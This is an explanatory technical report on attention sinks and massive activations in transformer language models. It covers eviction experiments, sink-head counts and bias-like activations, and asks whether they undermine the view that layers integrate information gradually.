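# Attention sinks and massive activations in language models, and whether they count against a uniform account of information integration

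## Attention, the residual stream and the idea of gradual integration

Attention sinks and massive activations occur in transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and most similar systems. In an attention sink, many of the model's attention heads place most of their weight on the first token or two of a text, even when that token is only a start marker or a punctuation mark. Massive activations are a handful of internal numbers, hundreds or thousands of times larger than those around them, that tend to appear at the same few tokens. Engineers run into both when they compress models or try to save memory on long texts.

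In a popular account of language models, information builds up gradually, with each step adding a little to a running estimate. Attention sinks and massive activations look neither gradual nor evenly spread. Whether they count against this account depends on exactly how it is stated. Researchers have mostly studied what causes them, what they are good for and how to get rid of them, rather than this question, so much of the answer is inferred from those results.

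### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The design described below is that of Meta's Llama models, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) presents it. Other open models, such as Qwen and Mistral, use nearly the same design.

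An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of d numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, and everything it computes takes the form of additions to these vectors. The running vector is the token's residual stream. Its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state, and each of its d coordinates is a channel. Two kinds of block take turns in adding to the stream: an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately. One of each makes a layer, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 64 blocks. Every block follows the same rule:

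h(i+1) = h(i) + F_i(RMSNorm(h(i)))

Here h(i) is the hidden state that enters block i, F_i is the function the block computes, and h(i+1) is the hidden state that enters the next block. In a feed-forward block, the rule applies to each token separately. In an attention block, h(i) stands for the hidden states of all the tokens, because F_i combines several of them.

RMSNorm is a normalisation that rescales a vector to a fixed length:

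RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of h. Real models also multiply each channel by a learned weight, which Sun and colleagues fold into the matrix that comes next. The operation keeps the direction of the hidden state and throws its length away. An invented example shows what that does to an extreme value. Take a vector of 4,096 entries, all of size 1. Its length is 64, and RMSNorm leaves it as it is. Now raise one entry to 1,000. The length becomes about 1,002, the large entry comes out at about 64, and all the others shrink to about 0.06, a sixteenth of what they were. One huge channel takes up nearly the whole of the fixed length.

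Each block takes a copy of the residual stream normalised by RMSNorm as input, then adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Almost all recent language models use this arrangement, which is called pre-norm. In the older post-norm arrangement, normalisation comes after the addition, so it rescales everything that earlier blocks added.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that pre-norm makes it harder for later blocks to change the stream's direction. Every block reads an input of the same length, so in an untrained model all blocks produce outputs of about the same expected size, while the stream they add to keeps growing. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Late updates are therefore small relative to the stream partly because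 of this design, and not only because late layers may be refining something.

Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel with separate weight matrices. A head multiplies the normalised hidden state of every token by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each token s and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The result is a score, z(t,s). (Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that scores can reflect distance.) A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever s comes after t, which stops any token from drawing on the text that follows it. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

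a(t,s) = exp(z(t,s)) / Σ_r exp(z(t,r))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens r. The head's output for t is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix merges the outputs of all heads into the vector that the block adds to the stream.

Softmax weights are never negative, and for each token t they add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A head therefore cannot exclude every token by giving them all low scores. To put little weight on most of the text, it has to put a lot of weight on the rest.

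Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always one and its hidden state never depends on the rest of the text. If every text opens with the same start marker, that marker has the same hidden state at a given depth in every text. The first token is also the only one that every other token can attend to.

The feed-forward block in Llama-type models is gated. For a normalised input x it computes

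F(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

where the three W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)), a smooth function that is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. W_gate and W_up map the input to a longer vector, typically three or four times as long, and W_down maps the product back to d channels. The block multiplies together two quantities that both depend on x, so along certain directions its output can grow with the square of the input, which becomes important in the account of how a massive activation forms. After the last block the model normalises the hidden state once more, multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary item, and gets a score for every candidate next token. A last softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

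### The two phenomena

A massive activation is a hidden-state value hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, found in a few channels of a few tokens. Sun and colleagues call these spike channels and spike tokens. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of the token's meaning, and a head that attends this way is a sink head. Massive activations are defined by the size of values in the residual stream and attention sinks by softmax weights, so neither definition implies the other, but the first token is very often both a spike token and an attention sink.

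### The iterative inference hypothesis

The gradual picture is usually called the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer slightly refines a running estimate carried in the residual stream. The hypothesis comes from earlier work on image recognition. By 2016 residual networks, which add each block's output to its input as transformers do, had made it feasible to train networks hundreds of layers deep. Experimenters could delete almost any layer of a trained residual network and lose little accuracy. In a conventional 15-layer network without the additive connections, deleting any one layer raised the error on a ten-class image test to about 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Experimenters could also shuffle the layers of a residual network, and the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. The deletion and shuffling results for residual networks fitted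 badly with the accepted view that each layer has its own level of abstraction (edges, then shapes, then objects).

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks work on the same features, with the first block giving a rough estimate and later blocks improving it. Let A be the value towards which a feature is converging and a(k) its value after block k. They defined the blocks as preserving the feature's identity if a(k) − A, averaged over inputs, is zero for every k, which implies that what each block adds must also average zero. They checked this condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. In three of its four stages the mean error stayed near zero, and in every stage the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, as expected if the blocks were refining an estimate. In the fourth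 stage the early estimates were too low.

People who cite this result often omit two limits. Greff and colleagues made the claim only within a stage, a run of blocks of equal width, and held that the level of representation changes between stages. A transformer has the same width throughout, so its design doesn't indicate where such a change would occur. They also tested residual layers in a small language model of the time, built around a recurrent network, and the layers did poorly. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 92.60 with plain layers, 91.32 with residual layers and 79.13 with gated layers that could overwrite part of their input. They attributed this to the task's need to replace some features outright.

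A year later Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the hypothesis the form in which transformer researchers now use it. Write L(h) for the loss that results from applying the final classifier to a hidden state h. If each block's output F_j is small, a Taylor expansion gives

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ_j F_j · ∂L/∂h_j

where the sum runs over the blocks after point i and ∂L/∂h_j is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left side, and one way to do so is to make every term in the sum negative. Each block then takes a small step downhill, much like a step of gradient descent carried out on the hidden state in place of the weights. The approximation needs small steps; for a large F_j the neglected terms matter and the argument no longer applies.

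Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in several image networks and found it negative throughout, most strongly in the higher blocks. But in two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its own length, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. So the paper that formalised iterative inference also reported that low blocks build new representations and high blocks refine them.

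For transformers, the main reference is *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden state at an intermediate depth, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens gives sensible guesses in some models and nonsense in others. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map and a learned constant for each layer before the prediction step. With that correction, the intermediate guesses tend to converge smoothly on the final answer, and perplexity falls from layer to layer.

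The same paper repeats the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, an open research model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's update and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. Belrose and colleagues compare this with random vectors of the same dimension, about 8.4 million, where only one cosine in twenty falls below −0.0006, so the alignment is certainly not chance. But even at a cosine of 0.05, only a quarter of one per cent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The test therefore shows that updates tend to point in a direction that lowers the loss, but doesn't explain what nearly all of each update does. It also treats a sequence of 2,048 tokens as a single long vector, so it can't show how individual tokens behave. When Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time, only the first proved crucial.

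Two other details in that paper fit poorly with a gradual account. First, Belrose and colleagues introduced the learned constant because layers may add vectors that are far from zero on average, and a model could come to rely on their sum as a fixed bias term. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the uncorrected lens favoured certain vocabulary items by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, a very large error. If layers do write a constant, they break the zero-average condition of Greff and colleagues, whatever their effect on the loss. Second, when the researchers compared hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B, they found that layer 4 introduced two outlier channels that dominated the statistics of every later layer. The representations drifted smoothly with depth only after the researchers removed those channels. They interpreted the smooth drift as the underlying pattern, but one could equally say that the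 model contains both a gradual process and an abrupt one, and that they had to exclude the abrupt one to see the gradual one.

Researchers have also tested more directly whether layers can stand in for one another. If depth is a series of refinements, running some layers again should refine the result further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes re-applying a range of layers in frozen models, with an interpolation step to keep the hidden states stable, and reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy. However, *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) cites an experiment on language models in which repeating a single layer severely degraded performance. The paper's own experiments are on transformers that make predictions from tables of data. There, a single layer trained to run in a loop did about as well as a six-layer model while using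 a fifth of the parameters. A transformer can evidently learn to work as a stack of interchangeable steps, but it is much less clear whether large language models work this way.

Balef and colleagues describe iterative inference as "non-competing" with the circuit hypothesis, according to which individual components have specialised roles along distinct pathways. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also weigh evidence of specialised heads and neurons against the refinement view, and propose four stages of depth. The two views can both be true if refinement describes how the prediction changes across layers and specialisation describes the components that change it. They conflict only if someone takes the smooth progress of the whole as evidence that all the parts are alike. Refinement of the prediction also doesn't account for the hidden state's other function,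 which is to supply keys and values to every later token. For a token at the start of a text, that function may be more important than predicting the next token.

### Three versions of a uniform account

The claim that all components integrate information gradually and in the same way can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears very differently on each. The labels for these meanings, additive, statistical and mechanistic, were coined for this report.

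The additive version is the claim that every block adds its output to a shared stream. Unrolling the update rule gives it at once:

h(i+1) = h(1) + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_i

with each F evaluated on the normalised stream as it stood at that block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for pre-norm models and adds that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is the same in substance: layers read from the stream, compute something locally and write the result back by addition.

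No pattern of activations can refute the additive version, because it follows from the architecture. If a value of 1,000 appears in one step and a later block removes it, the two updates are additions of 1,000 and −1,000. Only a different architecture would count against this version, such as one with a component that bypasses the stream, a gate that overwrites it, or normalisation after the addition. Post-norm models normalise after the addition, which is why *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) leaves open whether they fit the iterative view at all.

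The residual stream is additive by design, so its additivity tells us very little about what a particular model does. Some papers still draw strong conclusions from it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, states that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". Addition guarantees neither preservation nor incremental refinement, since any block can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative, and the terms of a sum need not be small or similar. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, describes a construction common in theoretical work, in which each layer writes only to channels that still hold zero. Such a transformer is perfectly additive but refines nothing, because every channel gets its value exactly once, as in a computer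 program without loops.

Additivity is also limited because blocks add their outputs to the residual stream but read it through RMSNorm, so the effects of those outputs on later blocks do not add up. In the earlier example, one large entry cut every other entry of the normalised vector by a factor of sixteen. A block that writes a massive activation to one channel can therefore change what all later blocks read in every channel.

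The statistical version is that the average effect of layers follows one law. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, an equation of motion for a document's hidden states that does not include the layer number. Such a law would fail if layers at certain depths departed from it in the same direction, in text after text, by more than the noise allows. A few strange tokens would not refute it, since a law about averages permits exceptions. But they can badly distort the average, as the two channels in Pythia 12B distorted the covariance, and researchers often discard such tokens before measuring, as Song and colleagues do. This is reasonable, but it limits the law to the remaining tokens. Showing that the law holds for all tokens would require putting the outliers back and checking that it still fits.

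The mechanistic version is the claim that every component does the same kind of work in small steps. People usually mean this version when they speak of gradual integration, and it is by far the easiest to contradict. A block that writes a value hundreds of times larger than anything its neighbours write would be evidence against "small steps". So would a block whose removal changes the model's behaviour far more than removing the blocks beside it, as is the case for the first layer of Pythia 6.9B. A component with a recognisably different job would be evidence against "the same kind of work". Examples would be a feed-forward block that writes nearly the same vector whatever the text, or a head that puts almost all its weight on one uninformative token while other heads in the same layer gather content.

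Taken strictly, the mechanistic version is a universal claim, so a single well-established exception refutes it. None of the main papers on iterative inference defends it in that form. Greff and colleagues confined their claim to stages, Jastrzębski and colleagues assigned the lower blocks a separate role, and Belrose and colleagues themselves reported that the first layer was exceptional. The version worth testing is therefore the weaker claim that most components make small and similar contributions most of the time. One odd block in 64 is little evidence against this claim. The number of exceptions matters, as does how much the model depends on them. If a majority of heads turned out to be sink heads, that would count against the weaker claim too.

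If a model could be trained to the same quality without the exceptions, they would still count against a uniform description of existing models, but they would no longer show that a transformer needs abrupt, specialised mechanisms to model language.

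## Evicting the first tokens: how attention sinks were found and measured

Attention sinks got their name in 2023, when researchers were trying to save memory. To write a new token, a language model needs the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, which are stored in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token, so very long conversations need a lot of memory. Models also predict badly once a text is longer than those they saw in training (4,096 tokens for Llama 2).

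An obvious remedy is to cache only a window of recent tokens and evict the oldest whenever a new one arrives. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this on four families of open models. Prediction got worse as soon as the first tokens left the cache, however far back they were by then. The loss ought to have been small, because nearby words carry most of the clues to the next word.

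### The eviction experiment

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache. When the cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, perplexity was 5,158.07 and the model's predictions were useless. When the first four tokens of the book replaced the four oldest of these, perplexity was 5.40, which means the model was about as unsure as if it had to choose among five or six equally likely tokens.

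In a second test, on 400,000 tokens of books, the researchers kept the size of the cache fixed (4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B, 2,048 for the others) and varied how many first tokens it held. These were the perplexities:

| First tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT 7B | Falcon 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
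| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

Llama 2 and MPT collapsed, which is how people usually describe the result, but Falcon and Pythia only got worse, by roughly 50 and 80 per cent. Keeping the first token was enough to restore three of the models, while Llama 2 7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 spread the sink role over several tokens because it never had a consistent first token in training. Its developers added start markers before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a more or less random token.

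"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested a dedicated sink by training models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model needed the first two tokens kept in the cache to reach its best perplexity of 18.05. A model trained with the same learned placeholder at the start of every text reached 18.01 when the placeholder was the only initial token kept. Removing the placeholder raised that model's perplexity to 1,235, while the ordinary model's rose to 27.87 without its first tokens. The dedicated sink thus made the model more dependent on a single token.

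To test whether the meaning of a book's first four tokens mattered, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the real tokens. The first token also cannot be restoring lost information, because the causal mask prevents its hidden state from summarizing the later text that the cache has dropped.

StreamingLLM, a practical method that keeps the first four tokens plus a window of recent ones, gave stable perplexity on texts of four million tokens. It doesn't extend how far back the model can retrieve information. In a test where a version of Llama 2 7B had to look up earlier lines with a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75 per cent of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

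### Why eviction does so much damage

The softmax formula explains most of this. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 999 other tokens a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the denominator is 2,981 + 999 = 3,980. The first token gets 2,981/3,980, or about 75 per cent of the attention, and each other token gets 1/3,980, or about 0.025 per cent.

If the first token is evicted, the denominator drops to 999 and each remaining token gets a weight of 1/999, about 0.1 per cent, which is four times its previous weight. In general, evicting a sink of weight a multiplies all other weights by 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.9.

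The remaining tokens keep their weights relative to one another, but the head's output grows. A sink token's value vector is usually short, so this head wrote roughly a quarter of the average of the other values into the residual stream before the eviction, and it writes the whole average afterwards. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the 4,096th token often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the bottom two. Eviction therefore increases the output of heads throughout the model, and later blocks receive inputs unlike any in training.

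The collapse by itself is weak evidence against gradual integration. A model built entirely from small, similar contributions would probably also fail if most of them quadrupled at once. The attention pattern behind the collapse is better evidence, because over much of the network, half or more of the attention goes to a token that carries no information about the text.

### Counting sink heads

Xiao and colleagues mostly showed sinks in pictures of attention weights. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, put a number on them. For each head, they average the attention weight on the first token over all T tokens of a text:

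α = (1/T) · Σ_t a(t,1)

A head counts as a sink head if its α is above 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that are sink heads. Gu and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, because the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would score about 0.07, well below the threshold. But Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best threshold.

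On ordinary text, the sink ratio was 77 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B, 97 per cent in Mistral 7B and 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Further training to follow instructions changed the ratio little in most of the models tested. On sequences of randomly chosen tokens, it was still 90 per cent in Llama 2 7B. Random tokens are a better control than the line breaks, which can themselves become sinks in the middle of a text.

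When Gu and colleagues used a text made of one token repeated 64 times, the ratio fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. These models add no position information to the hidden states, so all the copies start out identical. A weighted average of identical values is the same whatever the weights, so the copies stay identical in every layer, and all of them look like a first token. GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position, still had a ratio of 62 per cent. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vector for position 1 with that of another position, the sink moved to that other position.

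By this count, a large majority of heads in the models of 2023 and 2024 were sink heads. That counts against the claim that most components mainly gather information, but it's hard to say how strongly, because α is an average over positions. A head with an α of 0.4 may put 40 per cent of its attention on the first token at every position, or it may put all of its attention there at 40 per cent of positions and attend to the text normally at the rest. In both cases it still gathers content. Sink behaviour is also weak evidence of specialisation if 99 per cent of heads show it.

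### What produces a sink

To find out where sinks come from, Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, most with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and then grew more pronounced. They did not form when there was too little training data. They formed in all six position-encoding set-ups tested, including one with no encoding, and also in a post-norm model. The final sink ratio in the standard set-up was 18 per cent, far below that of large models, so these results may not carry over to them in every detail.

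The sink is usually on the first token, but the training data can shift it. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of each training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they fixed one token at the second or third position, the sink moved to that token. In models that could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the true first token, and the oldest token in later windows did not usually become a sink. This fits the eviction experiment, where the oldest token left in the cache did not replace the evicted one.

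Gu and colleagues conclude that the sink works like a key bias, a constant that takes up attention without contributing content. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's hidden state has a very large norm, but its keys and values have unusually small ones. An attention score is the product of the query's norm, the key's norm and the cosine of the angle between them. Since the first token's key has a small norm, its high score must come from pointing in nearly the same direction as most queries. Its value also has a small norm, so it adds little to the output.

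They tested this by giving each head a learned key that belonged to no token, with its value fixed at zero. The first token completely stopped being a sink, 73 per cent of heads used the artificial key instead, and the validation loss was practically unchanged (3.72 against 3.73). Adding a learned constant to the values, without a key, left the sink on the first token. When they gave the artificial key a large fixed value, heads went back to the first token, presumably because using the artificial key now disturbed their output. The rise from 18 to 73 per cent suggests that many more heads will use a sink if the model has one that adds nothing to their output.

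Heads would have no need for such a constant if their weights did not have to add up to one. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with a sigmoid,

a(t,s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(t,s)))

so that each weight depends only on its own score, and a head can give every token a weight near zero. The sink ratio in the small models fell from 18 to 0.44 per cent, with a slightly better loss. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, sinks came back, at 30 per cent. This pair of models differs only in the normalisation, which makes it the clearest evidence about the cause. In models with a billion parameters, the ratio was 45.11 per cent with softmax and 2.46 per cent with the unnormalised sigmoid, at a small cost in loss (3.10 against 3.07). Massive activations disappeared too.

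Sigmoid weights don't add up to one, so the researchers had to rescale them before applying the threshold. The 2.46 per cent figure therefore describes proportions that the model never used. Still, the result makes it unlikely that predicting text in itself requires sinks. Ran-Milo (2026) has since proved, in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, that softmax makes them unavoidable for one kind of task.

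### Measures that cannot be compared

Many researchers report the average attention weight on the first token rather than a share of heads. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) scores each head this way, excluding the first token's attention to itself. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports an average of 31.6 per cent for its small baseline models and cites 46.7 per cent for a model with 15 billion parameters, but neither figure is comparable with a sink ratio.

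Two models can give the first token the same average attention but have very different sink ratios. In a hypothetical model where every head gives the first token 31 per cent of its attention, the sink ratio is 100 per cent. In another, where a third of the heads give it 93 per cent and the rest give it none, the average is also 31 per cent, but the ratio is 33 per cent. If every head in the first model gave 29 per cent instead, the average would barely change, but the ratio would be zero.

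For a uniform account these are very different models, because all heads behave alike in the first and the second has two distinct kinds of head. Neither number alone is enough to distinguish the two cases reliably, which requires the whole distribution over heads. Averages can also be unstable. The 31.6 per cent is the mean of three training runs that differed only in their random seed and gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent.

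Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, measure the depth at which a sink forms. They use the threshold of 0.3 but apply it layer by layer and ignore the attention paid by the first sixteen tokens. They define a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half of the heads pass the threshold. In Qwen3 this was layer 3 for ten prompts and layer 7 for forty others, so the depth can vary with the text. An extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. By these criteria, the sink formed before the extreme activation for the ten prompts, which does not fit the simple account that the activation always comes first.

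### Recent models and other sink tokens

Sinks are no longer universal. Park, Choi and Lee (*ValueDiff*, 2026) measured the share of heads above 0.3 in eleven open models. The share was 86 to 90 per cent in two Llama 3 models and lower in Qwen3 and in Gemma 2 and 3, which normalise queries and keys or cap the scores. It was close to zero in Qwen3.5, which uses gated attention, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

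The figure for GPT-OSS-20B needs careful interpretation because each of the model's heads has a learned number that enters the softmax alongside the scores of the real tokens. Like the artificial key in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, this number can absorb attention, so the sink may have moved from the first token into a parameter. Some layers also attend only to a window of recent tokens, which excludes the first token of a long text. Yang and Song found a first-token sink in the layers with full attention and could strengthen it by editing earlier hidden states.

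The first token doesn't have to be a special marker to become a sink. Qwen2.5 has no start marker by default, and *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* reports that its sink falls on whatever token comes first. Sink positions vary more outside ordinary language models. Xiao and colleagues found that BERT, which reads text in both directions, attends heavily to the marker that separates sentences. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), models that also take images can have sinks on patches with little visual information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in a whole passage over several rounds, sinks move from round to round and often fall on masked positions or white space.

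Ordinary language models can also form sinks late in a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, examined long chains of reasoning in eleven model families. In DeepSeek-14B, the start marker and two tokens of the chat template became sinks together in the early layers. Other tokens, at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768, became sinks only after layer 22. These secondary sinks fell on words with little meaning, drew less attention than the first token and lasted between 2 and 22 layers. They occurred in several lines of Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. Wong and colleagues searched only for tokens whose hidden state points in almost exactly the same direction as the first token's, so they would have missed any sink whose hidden state points in another direction.

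Secondary sinks appear abruptly, but the tokens that become sinks are selected gradually. Their hidden states have ordinary length up to layer 22, and then a single feed-forward block turns them into sinks. When Wong and colleagues compared these tokens with other uninformative tokens, they found that the two groups had been diverging over the preceding layers and formed separate clusters by layer 19. Many blocks, both attention and feed-forward, contributed to this separation.

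## Zeroing a few numbers in Llama 2: massive activations as implicit biases

Sink tokens usually also carry massive activations. Researchers had seen such values in GPT-2 by 2021, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, made the first systematic study of them and gave them their name. (This is a different team from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who wrote *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.)

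Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same depth. For a short sentence, each layer of Llama 2 7B outputs about 40,000 values, one for each token and channel. In one hidden state, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. The fifth largest, 157, was also above 100 and nearly 800 times the median, but they find at most four massive activations in this model, so the criterion leaves some room for judgement. The boundary was much clearer in Llama 2 13B, where the two largest magnitudes were 1,264 and 781 and the third was 51.

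In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 channels, numbers 1415 and 2533, whatever the text. They occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A text with neither a full stop nor a line break has two massive activations instead of four. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B has them at the first token, at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

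The values appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B they appear just as suddenly, at layer 4. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations in these two models do not build up gradually over many layers.

Engineers who compress models already knew of outlier features, which are channels with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten of these in Llama 2 7B, and neither channel 1415 nor channel 2533 was among them.

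### Zero against the average

Across 100 sequences of text, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. The standard deviation was about 5.5 per cent of the average in both cases, and only about 1 per cent in the 13B model. For a value of median size in the 7B model, the standard deviation (0.3) was larger than the average (0.2).

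They then edited the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They set the values to zero in one condition and to their averages over the 100 sequences in the other. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 40 per cent.

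| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

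Setting at most four numbers to zero left the 7B model no better than guessing, but replacing the same numbers with their averages made almost no difference. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized values, which did no harm. This is a weak control, because changing 0.2 to 0 is a far smaller edit than changing 2,557 to 0.

Together, the two results suggest that massive activations act as a constant, much like a bias. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the bias b is a stored vector that is the same for every input x. Removing b would damage a model that had learned to rely on it, but replacing b with its average over inputs would change nothing, because b already equals that average. The same two edits to massive activations have nearly the same effects, although the model computes these activations anew for every text instead of storing them as a parameter.

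Setting these values to zero made the model's predictions collapse because it removed the part of the values that all texts have in common. A value can carry information about the text only if it differs from one text to another and later blocks use the difference. Setting the values to their averages removes all such differences, and the model predicted as well as before, so the collapse is not evidence that the values hold something vital about the text.

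The collapse after zeroing shows that the trained model depends on these values staying near their usual level, but not that a model trained without them would be worse. Zero is about 18 standard deviations from the average in the 7B model and more than 80 in the 13B model, so the edit puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Setting the values to their average fixes only their size. It doesn't change their locations, and in Llama 2 7B the location of the second pair depends on where the first sentence or line ends.

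The other 4,094 channels of a spike token can also vary, but RMSNorm shrinks them almost to zero. A hidden state with entries of 2,557 and −1,507 has a length of at least 2,968. After normalisation, the two large entries are roughly 55 and −32, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector from a spike token in every text.

### Learned biases in place of the constant

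Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that the model uses this constant in attention. From layer 3 of Llama 2 7B onwards, most of the attention goes to the spike tokens. Let C be the set of spike tokens. A head's output for token t is then the sum of two parts:

Σ_{s in C} a(t,s) · v(s) + Σ_{s not in C} a(t,s) · v(s)

where v(s) is the value vector of token s. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains the first word and the first full stop. The researchers found that the first part was almost the same for every t. They repeated this with four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and within a layer it again looked much the same from prompt to prompt. So the heads add a nearly constant vector to their output, which is an implicit bias. The evidence for this step is a set of plots from a single model, without a measure of how constant the vector is.

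If training produces massive activations in order to build such a bias, a model that has the bias from the start shouldn't need them. The researchers therefore gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ that belong to no token:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V ; v′ᵀ]

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens as rows, d is the number of entries in a key, and the brackets mean that k′ and v′ join the real keys and values as one extra entry. For a single token t with query q(t), the weight on token s becomes

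a(t,s) = exp(z(t,s)) / ( exp(q(t)·k′/√d) + Σ_r exp(z(t,r)) )

and the remaining weight falls on v′. A head can now place most of its weight on the extra entry and little on the text.

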